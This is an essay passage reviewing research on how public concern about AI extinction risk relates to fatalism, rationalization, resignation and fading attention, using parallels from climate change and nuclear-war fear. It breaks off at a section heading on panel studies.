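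At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey responses from the 89 of roughly 180 attendees who answered both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, rose from 50% to 70%.

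The median overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and it moved up by just one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Hearing frightening arguments for an hour evidently did not push these people into denial.

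Avoidance would be harder to detect. People who can't bear the subject are unlikely to spend an evening on a book with that title. Moussaoui and colleagues left avoidance out of their study because it is difficult to measure in an online survey. Another 40 people at Harvard answered only the first survey. Most may not have bothered with the second, but some could have left to avoid the subject.

Kestin and Soares did not ask people what they thought could be done about the danger, or whether they did anything afterwards. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, so many presumably thought that something could help. Kestin and Soares asked people to estimate the chance of extinction on the assumption that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded. An answer of 70% could therefore come from a fatalist, or from someone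 who thinks an international treaty would remove most of the danger.

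## Accepting what seems inevitable

People can also come to accept a bad prospect without ever being frightened by it. A translator who is certain that AI will soon do her job may tell herself that the work was dull anyway. Psychologists call this rationalization, which means judging something more favourably because one expects it or has to live with it. If many people rationalized AI, their concern would fall, as the stronger version of the claim about powerlessness predicts. Another translator may hate the prospect as much as ever but stop objecting to it. This is resignation, and it supports only the weaker version.

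### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people like an outcome more when they think it is likely. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave a questionnaire to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. It began with one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record. These ranged from a 51%–43% win for Al Gore to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

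Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher the more likely each seemed to win. Democrats also rated Gore higher the more likely he seemed to win, but their opinion of Bush shifted less, possibly only by chance. Independents and undecided voters showed no such pattern, which fits the researchers' prediction that people rationalize only outcomes they care about. "Sour grapes" is when people run down something good that they probably won't get, and "sweet lemons" is when they warm to something bad that is probably coming.

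Only about 17 Republicans read each forecast. The forecasts also showed how many other voters supported each candidate, which may be persuasive in itself. Kay and colleagues therefore based a second experiment on a decision that university officials would make. They told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or very small rise or cut in tuition fees. Students found a large rise less undesirable when it was likely, and a large cut less desirable when it was unlikely. The likelihood made no difference for small changes.

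The students still much preferred cuts to rises. Based on the statistics Kay and colleagues report, the direction of the change explained about 60% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, while the combined effect of likelihood and size explained about 6%. The text also mentioned Stanford's economic situation, so a likely rise may have seemed more necessary as well as more probable.

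People seem to rationalize a change more once it has happened than when it is only days away. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) found this for a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's presidency, comparing attitudes in the days just before and just after each took effect.

If people respond to AI the same way, they should come to accept it mainly when it reaches their own school or office, and forecasts about the 2030s should have less effect. But Americans' concern about AI rose as chatbots spread and has stayed high. Rationalization may have kept concern from rising further, but it has clearly not been strong enough to reduce it. AI also has no single starting date, unlike a ban or a presidency, so the jump in acceptance that Laurin observed may never come.

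Related findings have a mixed record. *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the failure of the largest attempt to repeat a classic experiment in which people argue for a view they reject and are then expected to find it more convincing. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists another failure, in Japan, to reproduce a 2005 finding by Kay and others about how people defend their society when something threatens it (*Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*). Neither attempt repeated the election or tuition experiments, but both are reasons for caution about two small studies from California.

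Instead of rationalizing the loss of a freedom, people sometimes resent it and value the freedom more, which psychologists call reactance. One proposed explanation is that people rationalize a restriction when it is certain and resist it when they might still escape it. If a school tells parents that it will definitely use AI to mark essays from September, some may start to see the advantages. If it says that the governors will vote on the plan next week, the same parents may turn up to object. If this explanation is right, telling people that advanced AI is certain to come may reduce opposition to it even if it persuades nobody that AI is safe.

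### Leaving it to the government

PsyPost's *Why do people defend unjust inept and corrupt systems* describes four conditions under which people tend to defend the status quo: the system is threatened, they depend on it, they can't escape it, or they have little personal control. Many people who worry about AI meet several of these conditions.

Dependence may also make people avoid learning about a problem. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, propose that people who find an issue too complicated feel dependent on the government to deal with it. Because doubting someone you depend on is uncomfortable, they come to trust the government more, and then avoid news that might disturb that trust.

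In the first of five studies, 48 students read about two obscure energy technologies. Those who got a description full of jargon trusted the government more to manage the technologies than those who got a simple one (6.3 against 5.4 on a nine-point scale). The last study tested the whole chain with 58 Canadians in spring 2010, during an economic downturn. They read either a plain or a technical account of how the economy works:

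| Average answer | Plain account | Technical account |
|---|---|---|
| Things they could do to get through the recession, out of 18 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| How much people depend on the government to fix things (1–9) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trust in the government to manage the economy (1–9) | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Wish to avoid learning about the economy (1–7) | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Even after people read the technical account, their average wish to avoid the subject was below the midpoint of the scale, so most of them probably still wanted to learn about it. The researchers randomized only which text people read, so the links between dependence, trust and avoidance are correlations.

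In a study of 163 Americans, some read that the United States had 240 years of recoverable oil left, and others that it had only 40. People who found the management of oil and coal complicated were more eager to avoid the subject than people who found it simple, but only if they had read the 40-year figure. In a group of 197 other Americans, the people hardest hit by the recession were less interested in gloomy or ambiguous articles about the economy after reading a technical account of the economy, but no less interested in optimistic ones. Someone who finds AI baffling might likewise be less willing to read about a danger five years away than about one fifty years away.

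These samples were small, and several results only just reached statistical significance, which makes them less likely to hold up. The theory may also be a poor fit for AI, because in the theory avoidance protects people's trust in the government, and most Americans have little confidence in their government to regulate AI.

### Resignation about privacy

Resigned people accept an outcome without persuading themselves that they like it. Most research on resignation about technology is about online privacy, according to *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026). Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick found in 2016 that young adults generally knew the risks of sharing personal data but thought it futile to protect themselves. That same year, Christian Hoffmann, Christoph Lutz and Giulia Ranzini used the term "privacy cynicism" for a similar attitude in Germany, a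 sense of powerlessness and mistrust that makes precautions seem pointless.

In 2019, Nora Draper and Joseph Turow introduced the term "digital resignation" for the feeling people have when they want to control their data but believe they can't. They see it as a rational response to the unequal power between companies and users. A woman who wants to keep her phone number from advertisers could spend an evening changing the settings of thirty apps, but a friend could still share it by uploading his address book, so she would be sensible not to bother. Their paper, *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation*, holds companies partly responsible for the feeling.

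But people who reasonably give up on protecting themselves can still have good reason to seek political change. The same woman may have good reason to support a law against selling phone numbers, since it would apply to her friend's apps too. Someone who sees no point in avoiding chatbots may be more interested in regulating them for the same reason.

### "AI resignation" among German students

Siebold and colleagues extend the idea to AI. In 2024 and 2025, they held workshops with German high school students aged 15 to 18 on topics such as data protection, social media and the stories people tell about AI. Students repeatedly expressed hopelessness about the future and doubts about their own influence. The researchers call this "AI resignation", a sense that AI is overpowering and inevitable and that the future is therefore closed to change.

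Researchers describe four conflicts that push students towards accepting what seems inevitable. Students enjoy their apps but feel dependent on them. One boy who had lost the ability to be bored said of his phone, "Like, what else am I supposed to do?" Students use ChatGPT for schoolwork but fear for their own abilities ("I think we're all just getting dumber"). They set screen-time limits, then turn the limits off and blame their own weakness rather than the design of the apps. AI also seems to threaten their ambitions. An 11th grader said, "I always wanted to become an architect, but now I don't know anymore".

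These remarks show that some teenagers connect AI with a loss of control, and how they describe it. They don't show how common the feeling is, because the workshop participants were not a random sample. Some of the gloom may also have come from the workshop topics, such as how companies predict people's behaviour. There is no comparison with students who feel less resigned, so it remains unclear whether resigned students do less. Siebold and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations.

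The term also covers several different conditions. The boy with the phone is struggling with a habit, and a law on advanced AI would not help him much. The would-be architect is forecasting the job market, and choosing another career could be a sensible response. Neither says that political action is useless.

Siebold and colleagues' boldest claim is that when people keep using AI systems they distrust, because they think they have no choice, they help make AI's spread inevitable. This is plausible where a product needs users. If half the teachers in a school refused to use an AI marking tool, the school would probably drop it. The claim is less plausible for the most advanced systems, which companies may go on developing even if many people refuse to use them.

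### If people expect AI to take their jobs

The most direct experiments on AI and political withdrawal are about work. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most countries, people tended to think that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, even after the researchers controlled for political views, social background and attitudes to technology. Such engagement includes taking part in discussions and helping to shape technology policy, according to *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a press release from Granulo's university, LMU Munich.

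To test whether pessimism about jobs causes people to disengage, the researchers ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,202 people in Britain and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read a scenario in which AI replaces human labour, and others read one in which it creates jobs. In both countries, those who read about replacement reported losing more trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier version of the paper reported the same result for 400 Americans, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

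The effect could still be small. If half the participants read each scenario, an experiment with 1,200 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.16 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who read about replacement would be less willing to engage than about 56% of those who read about new jobs. With only two scenarios, the experiment also can't show whether reading about replacement discouraged people or reading about new jobs encouraged them.

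AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* makes clear that the study also did not test why the scenarios had this effect. People may have felt powerless, but they might instead have blamed politicians for allowing the job losses, or decided to spend their time retraining rather than going to meetings. Granulo suggests telling the public that AI's future "is not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it. This would be a good test of the powerlessness explanation, because it would leave the threat to jobs in place and change only whether people think anyone can reduce it.

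A larger experiment points the other way. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, while a control group read none. They then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org:

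| Statement | Wanting politicians to intervene, compared with the control group | Willing to sign a petition, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No reliable change |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. The pessimistic statement made people want more government action without making them less willing to sign. The optimistic statement did more to discourage signing, mainly because fewer people chose the pessimistic petition. They may have seen less to protest about.

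Part of the disagreement with Granulo and colleagues may come from the wording. Battiston's pessimistic politician promised policies to protect workers, so readers learned of a danger and a remedy together. In terms of Witte's model, the statement gave them a reason to expect that action would help. The studies also measured different outcomes, and signing a petition is easier than taking part in debates about technology. Even so, about 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. Granulo and colleagues measured willingness to engage, which may predict behavior just as poorly.

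The effects also seem to fade quickly. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected which policies they wanted. Reading one gloomy scenario is therefore unlikely to turn anyone away from politics for long, though people who read them every week might react differently.

Pessimism about jobs can also go with strong political demands. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected AI to replace workers' skills and have a range of other bad economic effects, and this group favoured taxing and regulating AI. A cashier may want a tax on self-service tills without expecting to do anything to bring it about. She would appear opposed to AI in a policy poll but resigned in a study of engagement.

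### Climate fatalism

The best survey evidence on fatalism itself is about climate change. In two surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 nations, people who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and more willing to pay to address it. Both were less common among people who thought climate change was unstoppable, and seeing the danger appeared to make less difference to what they did. This fits the weaker version of the claim, although some people may call the problem hopeless because they don't want to pay.

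Fatalism is easy to confuse with low expectations of governments. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports a survey of 3,524 adults in March 2026. About six in ten said the United States and other countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, and a quarter said they would. Among Democrats, the share who expected too little action rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026.

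But Democrats still care and are still asking for action. In the same survey, 87% said the federal government was doing too little. Among Democrats who thought climate change was already doing at least some harm to the country, 80% said the federal government could do a lot about it. They evidently believe that governments can act but will not.

Polls on AI should also ask separately whether governments will do enough to control advanced AI and whether they could control it if they tried. The answers may be very different, and only a "no" to the second question comes close to fatalism.

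Some explanations of inaction might themselves encourage fatalism. A popular one is that evolution equipped people to deal with a predator in the bushes but not with distant, abstract threats. *Wired to fail?* (2026), a study for a sociology meeting in August, is designed to test whether this account discourages people by making inaction seem natural. It randomly assigns people to read the evolutionary account, a text about successful climate campaigns or something unrelated, then measures their fatalism, confidence in collective action, support for policies and intended actions. The abstract reports no results, so the idea remains a hypothesis. The same hypothesis applies to AI, because telling people that the public is too powerless to stay concerned could also discourage them.

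### Talk of inevitability as a forecast

Critics of the AI industry see the same danger in how the industry talks about AI. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) argues that people see AI as inevitable partly because of stories in which technology advances regardless of what anyone wants. The paper collects examples of individuals and groups who have defied such stories. Siebold and colleagues go further and treat claims of inevitability as a strategy. They cite Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, in which executives answer calls for regulation by saying that competitors would overtake them if they slowed down.

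The executives benefit if people believe this, but it may also be true. Suppose ten developers agree to pause work on a dangerous system, and each has a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten keep it is only about 35%. A person with no stake in any AI company could do this calculation and conclude that someone will probably build the system. To change that person's mind, critics have to show that the agreement could be stronger, not just point out who profits from the forecast.

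Even a sincere forecast can affect what it predicts. For example, two companies might each gain 10 if both paused. A company that raced would gain 6 whatever its rival did, and one that paused alone would gain nothing. Each should then pause if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do so. Both pause if they put the chance at 70%, but if a year of speeches about an unstoppable race lowers their estimate to 50%, both race, fulfilling the forecast.

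The speeches would make no difference if a company could gain 12 by racing while its rival paused, because racing would then be better whatever the rival did. A government could still change the result by imposing a penalty of 7 on each company that raced, which would make pausing the better choice in every case. The forecast that both will race is therefore correct only if no government imposes such a penalty, which depends partly on whether voters think it is worth asking for.

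## Attention that fades without despair

A person can stop following AI without deciding that its course is fixed. A father who read about AI every evening in spring may spend the autumn looking after a parent with dementia. He would still tell a pollster that AI is a serious risk, but he doesn't feel helpless about it because he hardly thinks about it. If most people who disengage are like him, campaigners who try to restore people's sense of influence are addressing a problem that most of these people don't have.

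### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of fading interest comes from Anthony Downs, the economist who showed why voting seldom pays. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans rarely focus on one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and nobody has solved it. He described five stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it might look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
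| Pre-problem | Experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention | Researchers discuss loss of control at conferences |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | Dramatic events alarm the public, which expects a quick solution | A chatbot startles millions of people, and politicians promise rules within a year |
| Realizing the cost of progress | People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and large sacrifices | Voters hear that strict rules could delay new medicines |
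| Gradual decline of intense interest | People become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue reaches the second stage | Newspapers move on to a war or a recession |
| Post-problem | Interest stays low, with occasional revivals, but new institutions carry on | A safety agency tests AI systems while few people watch |

At the third stage, people also discover that the problem comes partly from things they like, as smog comes partly from their own cars. They may then decide that a solution isn't worth giving those things up, which is different from feeling powerless. A man who says "nothing can be done about AI" may think a solution is possible but not want to give up the assistant that writes his reports.

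In the fourth stage of Downs's cycle, people lose interest for several reasons. Discouragement is close to low response efficacy, and pushing away frightening thoughts is a form of fear control. Only boredom and the arrival of a new issue explain the decline without powerlessness. A rise and fall in newspaper coverage of AI would therefore fit the cycle, but would not show why people lost interest.

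AI may not complete Downs's issue-attention cycle. He expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit many others, and aren't exciting in themselves. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well so far but not the third, since AI companies keep releasing products that people want to read about.

### A finite pool of worry

One explanation for the fourth stage is that people can only worry about so much at once, which psychologists call the finite pool of worry. In an early study described by Grist (2010), farmers in Argentina rated their worry about political, economic and climate risks, then saw a climate forecast. They became more worried about the climate and less about politics, although the political risks had not changed. In California, residents of counties with rising unemployment were less likely to choose the environment as the most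 important policy issue.

The Californian result is weaker evidence of falling concern than it looks, because asking people for the single most important issue measures salience rather than concern. Respondents who switch their answer from the environment to unemployment may still worry about the environment as much as before.

Worry might also spread from one danger to another, an idea called affect generalization. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts this idea with the finite pool and with a third possibility, that people deliberately put a slow danger aside while they deal with an urgent one. Researchers could test these ideas during the pandemic because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry at the same time.

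For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions, respondents rated climate change just as serious in 2020 as in 2019. Their rating of the threat to themselves and their families fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the reverse.

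Attention changed much more. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, too few to have halved the climate share just by adding to the number of tweets, so people were talking about the climate less.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change and terrorism, but did not worry about them less. The published article, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), concludes that attention may be finite but finds limited evidence that worry is. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites some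 evidence that worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

Surveys may also miss this kind of decline. In experiments, Leaf Van Boven and others found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk for even a moment made it seem more frightening, according to their university, CU Boulder. A survey question about climate change also directs attention to a risk, so it could revive a worry that the respondent had not felt for months, and the researcher would record no change. Polls on AI have the same weakness, so they could show steady concern even if people hardly ever thought about AI between polls.

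### How Americans stopped fearing nuclear war

In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the issue soon dropped off the list (Boyer, 1984, *From Activism to Apathy*). The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

The weapons remained. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 still allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after it than in the five years before. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought people had deadened their feelings because they could not bear the prospect of annihilation, a response he called psychic numbing. Boyer found this explanation suggestive but incomplete. The prospect was just as unbearable in 1959, when thousands were protesting, so numbing alone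 can't explain why the protests faded.

He gave several more specific reasons. Treaties created an impression of progress, and tests no longer put radioactive ash in the air and strontium-90 in the milk. Nuclear power gave the atom a friendlier image. According to deterrence theory, the weapons existed so that nobody would use them. The Vietnam War then drew attention away. In a 1969 Gallup poll that let people name two or three important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% nuclear war. Even SANE, the main group against nuclear testing, put disarmament ninth on the agenda for its July 1966 board meeting, after Vietnam and related matters.

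Vietnam is the clearest example of one issue crowding out another, but it probably didn't start the decline. The editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noticed the public's changed mood in January 1964, a year before the war's major escalation. The test ban fits the timing better, and on this account most people first felt safer and later turned to other concerns. Helplessness may have played some part, because nuclear strategy became so technical that it frustrated even citizens who wanted to follow it.

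### The second rise and fall

Fear of nuclear war had returned by the early 1980s. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993). By 1989 the figure had fallen to 29%. These fears seem to have affected behavior. In surveys from 1990, people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money, even after the researchers controlled for many economic and psychological differences.

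Fewer Americans expected a nuclear war in the second poll than in the first, though people resigned to one should have gone on expecting it. Denial could also have lowered their estimates, but people have most reason to deny a danger when it frightens them most, and these estimates fell as the danger receded. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles, and the number of warheads dropped rapidly towards the end of the Cold War. Arms control and better relations are therefore a more natural explanation than resignation. Two polls six years apart can't show whether the fear began to fall before or after the treaty, and 1983 was an unusually tense year to start from.

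Later events also count against resignation, because people could still become afraid after thirty quiet years. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that perceived risk stayed lower for decades after the Cold War and then rose substantially, particularly after Russia's war on Ukraine began. The German political foundation FES found in a survey during that war that 55% of Germans and 75% of Poles were worried about nuclear escalation.

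### What anti-nuclear activists believed

At the height of the 1980s alarm, most people still did nothing. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the average American expected to die in a nuclear war if one came but seldom worried about it. About 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, yet few signed a petition or wrote a letter. Two small groups were more active:

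| | Can citizens help prevent nuclear war? | Could I survive it? | How often do I think about it? | What do I do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizen | No | No | Seldom | Nothing |
| Anti-nuclear activist | Yes | No | Several minutes a day | Write to Congress, donate |
| Survivalist | No | Yes | Probably often | Build a shelter, store food |

Activists differed from other people in both efficacy and salience, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered more. It also can't show whether their confidence led to their activism or resulted from it. The survivalists felt politically powerless and thought war was likely, but they had not given up. They put their effort into the one thing they thought would work, which was preparing to survive a war. People who fear AI have no obvious way to prepare that is comparable to building a fallout shelter.

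Fiske doubted that the average citizen's calm needed a special explanation. Most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, and if they are right that protest would achieve nothing, staying calm isn't irrational. She also warned that alarmed researchers may assume everyone else is alarmed too and suppressing it. People who study the risks of AI could easily make the same mistake.

In November 1983, an American television network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. For several weeks, both viewers and non-viewers thought about nuclear war more often, probably because the film received so much news coverage. Then the effect faded. In one study, both groups also felt more hopeless afterwards. But the film had essentially no effect on people's policy preferences or their sense of political influence. Some viewers contacted anti-nuclear groups,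 mainly to ask for information.

### Boredom and habituation

People can also lose interest in a danger simply because they have heard about it so often, an effect called habituation. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, a presidential adviser, warned that time "habituates us to existing conditions", which then seem less threatening.

Some habituation is reasonable. Suppose a woman thinks the yearly chance of a nuclear war is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Ten years without one would be unsurprising if the chance were 0.1%, but only 35% likely if it were 10%. After those ten years, she should lower her belief in the higher figure from 50% to about 26%. The same reasoning is much weaker for AI, because ten safe years with weak systems are little evidence about the next year with a far stronger one.

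Boredom is an unpleasant state in which a person can't keep paying attention to something or sees no meaning in it. *Climate change boredom* (Petrescu-Mag, Petrescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2023 survey of 813 Romanians about their boredom with climate change, their worry about it and their intentions to act. People who were more bored intended to do less, but the link was weak. A one standard deviation difference in boredom went with a 0.12 standard deviation difference in intention, compared with 0.41 for worry.

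More surprisingly, worried people were about as bored as everyone else. This fits the studies of COVID-19, in which attention fell while concern held steady. A person can be frightened of climate change and still be bored by another documentary about it.

But boredom and powerlessness may not be separate explanations. In the Romanian survey, people who doubted that their own cooperation would matter were more bored, perhaps because they saw nothing useful to do. However, Petrescu-Mag and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nathaniel Geiger and others in which boredom predicted weaker intentions to act on climate change and helplessness did not.

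Because the survey took place only once, the link may run the other way, with people finding the subject dull because they never intended to do anything. The researchers also adapted their questions from a scale of environmental apathy, and it is unsurprising that apathetic people plan to do less. Boredom overlapped heavily with low commitment to the goal of limiting climate change, which helps explain why the model accounted for as much as 67% of the variation in boredom. Rural people were also underrepresented, making up only 11% of the sample but almost half of Romania's population.

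### Telling indifference from fatalism

People who have drifted away from an issue and people who think it is hopeless may look the same in an ordinary month. They should react differently to news:

| Why people disengaged | After alarming news | After news of a credible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Other issues crowded AI out | Interest returns quickly, then fades | Little change if AI is out of the news |
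| They are bored with the subject | Interest returns if the news is really new | Interest may return if the remedy is new |
| They think the danger has passed | Concern and interest both return | Little change |
| They feel powerless | Little change, or they avoid the subject | They become more active |
| They think the outcome is fixed | Little change | Little change, unless they stop believing this |

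A fatalist may read all about a disaster and still do nothing, so researchers would need to measure actions, such as letters to politicians, as well as attention to alarming news. They would also need to follow the same individuals over time, because newcomers could mask the loss of people who had given up. The nuclear example has the same problem, since many of the people who became afraid in 2022 were children or not yet born in 1989.

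Pollsters could also ask about hopelessness directly. Powell's master's thesis on nuclear anxiety in the early 1980s cites a study of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984 that separated "nuclear concern" from "nuclear despair". Most AI polls measure only concern.

The nuclear case mostly passes the test for fading attention. Fear returned in the early 1980s after more than a decade of apparent apathy, and again after 2022. The reaction to *The Day After* was as quick and short-lived as the first row of the table predicts. Crowding out could explain why people stop thinking about a danger. But Americans' sense of political influence stayed low throughout, and this powerlessness may explain why they did so little even when they were paying attention.

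The return of concern about AI in Gallup's polls after 2025 suggests the same pattern, but those polls measure opinion, and the test requires a measure of attention. Evensen and colleagues' method would work well for AI. Researchers could count articles, posts and searches about AI risk in the weeks around alarming events, starting with the May 2023 statement in which leaders of AI companies compared the risk of extinction to pandemics and nuclear war. They should leave out searches for "AI" alone, which mostly come from people looking for a chatbot.

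If similar events keep producing equally high peaks in attention that fade within weeks, people are probably turning to other issues. If the peaks shrink each time, people may be getting bored with the warnings, getting used to them, or giving up. Comparing the peaks with the number of letters to politicians would help distinguish these explanations. If people kept searching as much but wrote fewer letters each time, a loss of faith in political action would be a likelier explanation than boredom or familiarity.

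## Whether a sense of influence keeps people engaged

In many surveys, people who believe they can influence a public problem do more about it than people who don't. It is much less certain that the belief causes them to act, and there is very little evidence on whether it keeps them active for more than a few weeks. The studies are about climate change or politics in general, not AI. Those on political action, such as marching or writing to officials, apply better to AI than those on saving energy at home, because no household habit makes advanced AI safer.

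### People who feel influential do more

In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, who later proposed the idea of participative efficacy, worked with Tom Postmes and Russell Spears to combine earlier studies of protests, petitions and other collective action. People were more likely to take part, or intend to, if they believed the group could succeed (a correlation of 0.34), felt a sense of injustice (0.35) or identified with the group (0.38). Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren repeated the analysis in 2021 with about 400 samples, adding morality as a fourth motive, and again found that people who believed the group could succeed were more likely to act.

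A correlation of 0.34 is moderate. If efficacy and action both follow a bell curve, about 61% of people with above-average efficacy are also above average in action, compared with 39% of everyone else. But people with one of these motives tend to have the others too. A union member whose employer plans to replace half the staff with AI may feel wronged, loyal to her colleagues and confident in the union, and a correlation can't show which of these feelings led her to strike.

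Uysal, Vestergren and colleagues also found this association in data on 18,746 people in 12 countries. Environmental concern and efficacy beliefs both predicted collective action on the environment, though how strongly depended on the country. This fits Gregersen and colleagues' finding that worry is more strongly associated with saving energy among people who expect the savings to work.

*Evidence for motivated control* reports two surveys, one covering several countries and one in Germany, in which people with stronger negative emotions about the climate had more confidence in what they could do and also did more. We would expect the opposite if frightening problems simply made people feel helpless. The paper suggests that distress makes people look for something they can control. But activists may worry more, feel more capable and do more without the worry having caused the confidence.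 In the German survey, less adaptive kinds of worry were more weakly linked to people's confidence in what they could do as individuals, so distress may stop helping when people cannot manage it.

### Confidence in government

A paper published in June 2026 found that belief in government was the strongest predictor of engagement with climate change, ahead of beliefs about individual action. According to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *4 key facts about what motivates climate action*, this held for advocacy, political participation, financial contributions and lifestyle changes. Republicans had less confidence in government action on the climate than Democrats, but confidence and engagement were especially closely linked among Republicans.

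The result suggests that people campaign for government action when they think governments can deliver it. However, the belief in question, that public bodies "can and will respond" to collective threats, combines ability and willingness. Most Democrats in Pew's 2026 climate survey believed public bodies could respond, but not that they would.

Madalina Vlasceanu, one of the researchers, says that government action and public participation reinforce each other, but a correlation can't establish that. People who already support climate policies have a reason to campaign for them and to think they would work, and people who dislike them have a reason to call them useless. This might explain the pattern among Republicans, since the few who favour government action on the climate probably differ from other Republicans in many other ways.

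The result may also not be independent of a large experiment that Vlasceanu and others published that January. The same four kinds of engagement were measured in both studies, so they may share participants. Until someone compares the samples, it is safer not to count the two papers as separate evidence.

Government successes don't automatically make people more confident in government. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability describes surveys of 5,000 Americans about clean-energy investments that followed the federal Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The surveys found no evidence that people connected new factories and jobs near them with the law, and people often credited state or local leaders instead. A law that prevented an AI disaster would be even harder to credit, because nobody would see the disaster it prevented.

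### Differences between people and changes within them

Surveys that question people once can only compare one person with another. A campaigner needs to know something else, namely whether the *same* person would do more after coming to feel more influential. The two can differ completely. Suppose three people rate their influence over AI policy from 1 to 10 and count the letters they have written in the past six months:

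| | Influence in spring | Letters in spring | Influence in autumn | Letters in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Beth | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In both surveys, people who feel more influential write more letters, and in the spring survey each extra point of influence goes with one more letter. But people didn't write more or less when their own sense of influence changed. Omar gained a point, Beth and Carla each lost one, and all three wrote as many letters as before. A campaigner therefore has no evidence here that making people feel more influential would lead them to write more. Perhaps Carla has a politically active family, which gave her both her confidence and her habit of writing.

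Some panel studies separate the two by comparing each person with their own average. They test whether someone who felt more powerless than usual in one survey was less active than usual in the next. This removes the influence of anything about the person that stays the same, such as upbringing or temperament, but not of events that change both feelings and actions, such as losing a job or having a baby.

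The method also can't show whether long-standing powerlessness has an effect. Someone who has felt powerless for twenty years will feel about as powerless in February as in May, and the analysis uses only changes from each person's average. A finding of no effect within people therefore means that ordinary ups and downs in the feeling don't matter much, but a lifetime of feeling powerless still could.

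### What panels have found

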